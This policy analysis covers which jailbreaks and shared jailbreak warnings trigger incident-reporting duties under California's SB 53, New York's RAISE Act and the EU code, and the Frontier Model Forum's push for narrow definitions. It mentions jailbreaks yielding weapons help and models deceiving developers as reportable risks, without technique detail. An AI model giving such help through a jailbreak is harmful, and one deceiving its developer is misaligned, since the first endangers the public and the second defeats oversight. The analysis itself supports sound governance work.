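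A jailbreak by itself usually isn't a reportable incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, certain injuries involving stolen model weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. One example of a catastrophic risk is that a model could give expert-level help with a chemical weapon and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a developer discovers a jailbreak that produces such help and fixes it before anyone is hurt, SB 53 doesn't appear to require an incident report. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, so its reporting rule is probably similar.

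The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But a developer that has signed the code must update the safety report it gives the AI Office if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could require this update before anyone used it to cause harm.

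### Can a voluntary warning trigger these duties?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. It wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, it described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

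The California and EU definitions of an incident depend mainly on what happened, so sharing a jailbreak doesn't turn it into one. But a warning can give the recipient knowledge that starts a deadline. If developer A tells developer B about a technique, and B searches its logs and discovers that somebody used it in a deadly attack, B then has 15 days to report to California. B might also have to update its EU safety report after confirming that a universal jailbreak from A works on its model.

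The FMF's concern is therefore real, but most jailbreaks would never trigger these duties. When a warning does trigger them, the company has learned something that the government has good reason to know about. Exempting whatever a company learned from a competitor would let it keep a deadly attack secret just because the first clue came through the FMF.

A confidential exchange also can't by itself keep policymakers and the public informed, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. If five companies quietly fix the same weapons jailbreak before anyone uses it, they may not have to file incident reports, and the public may never learn how close the jailbreak came to causing harm.

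Lawmakers could protect sharing while keeping the duty to report harm. For example, they could specify that passing on or receiving a jailbreak is never a reportable event and that regulators can't treat it as an admission of fault. In return, the FMF could give governments the sort of statistics on jailbreaks and fixes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published.
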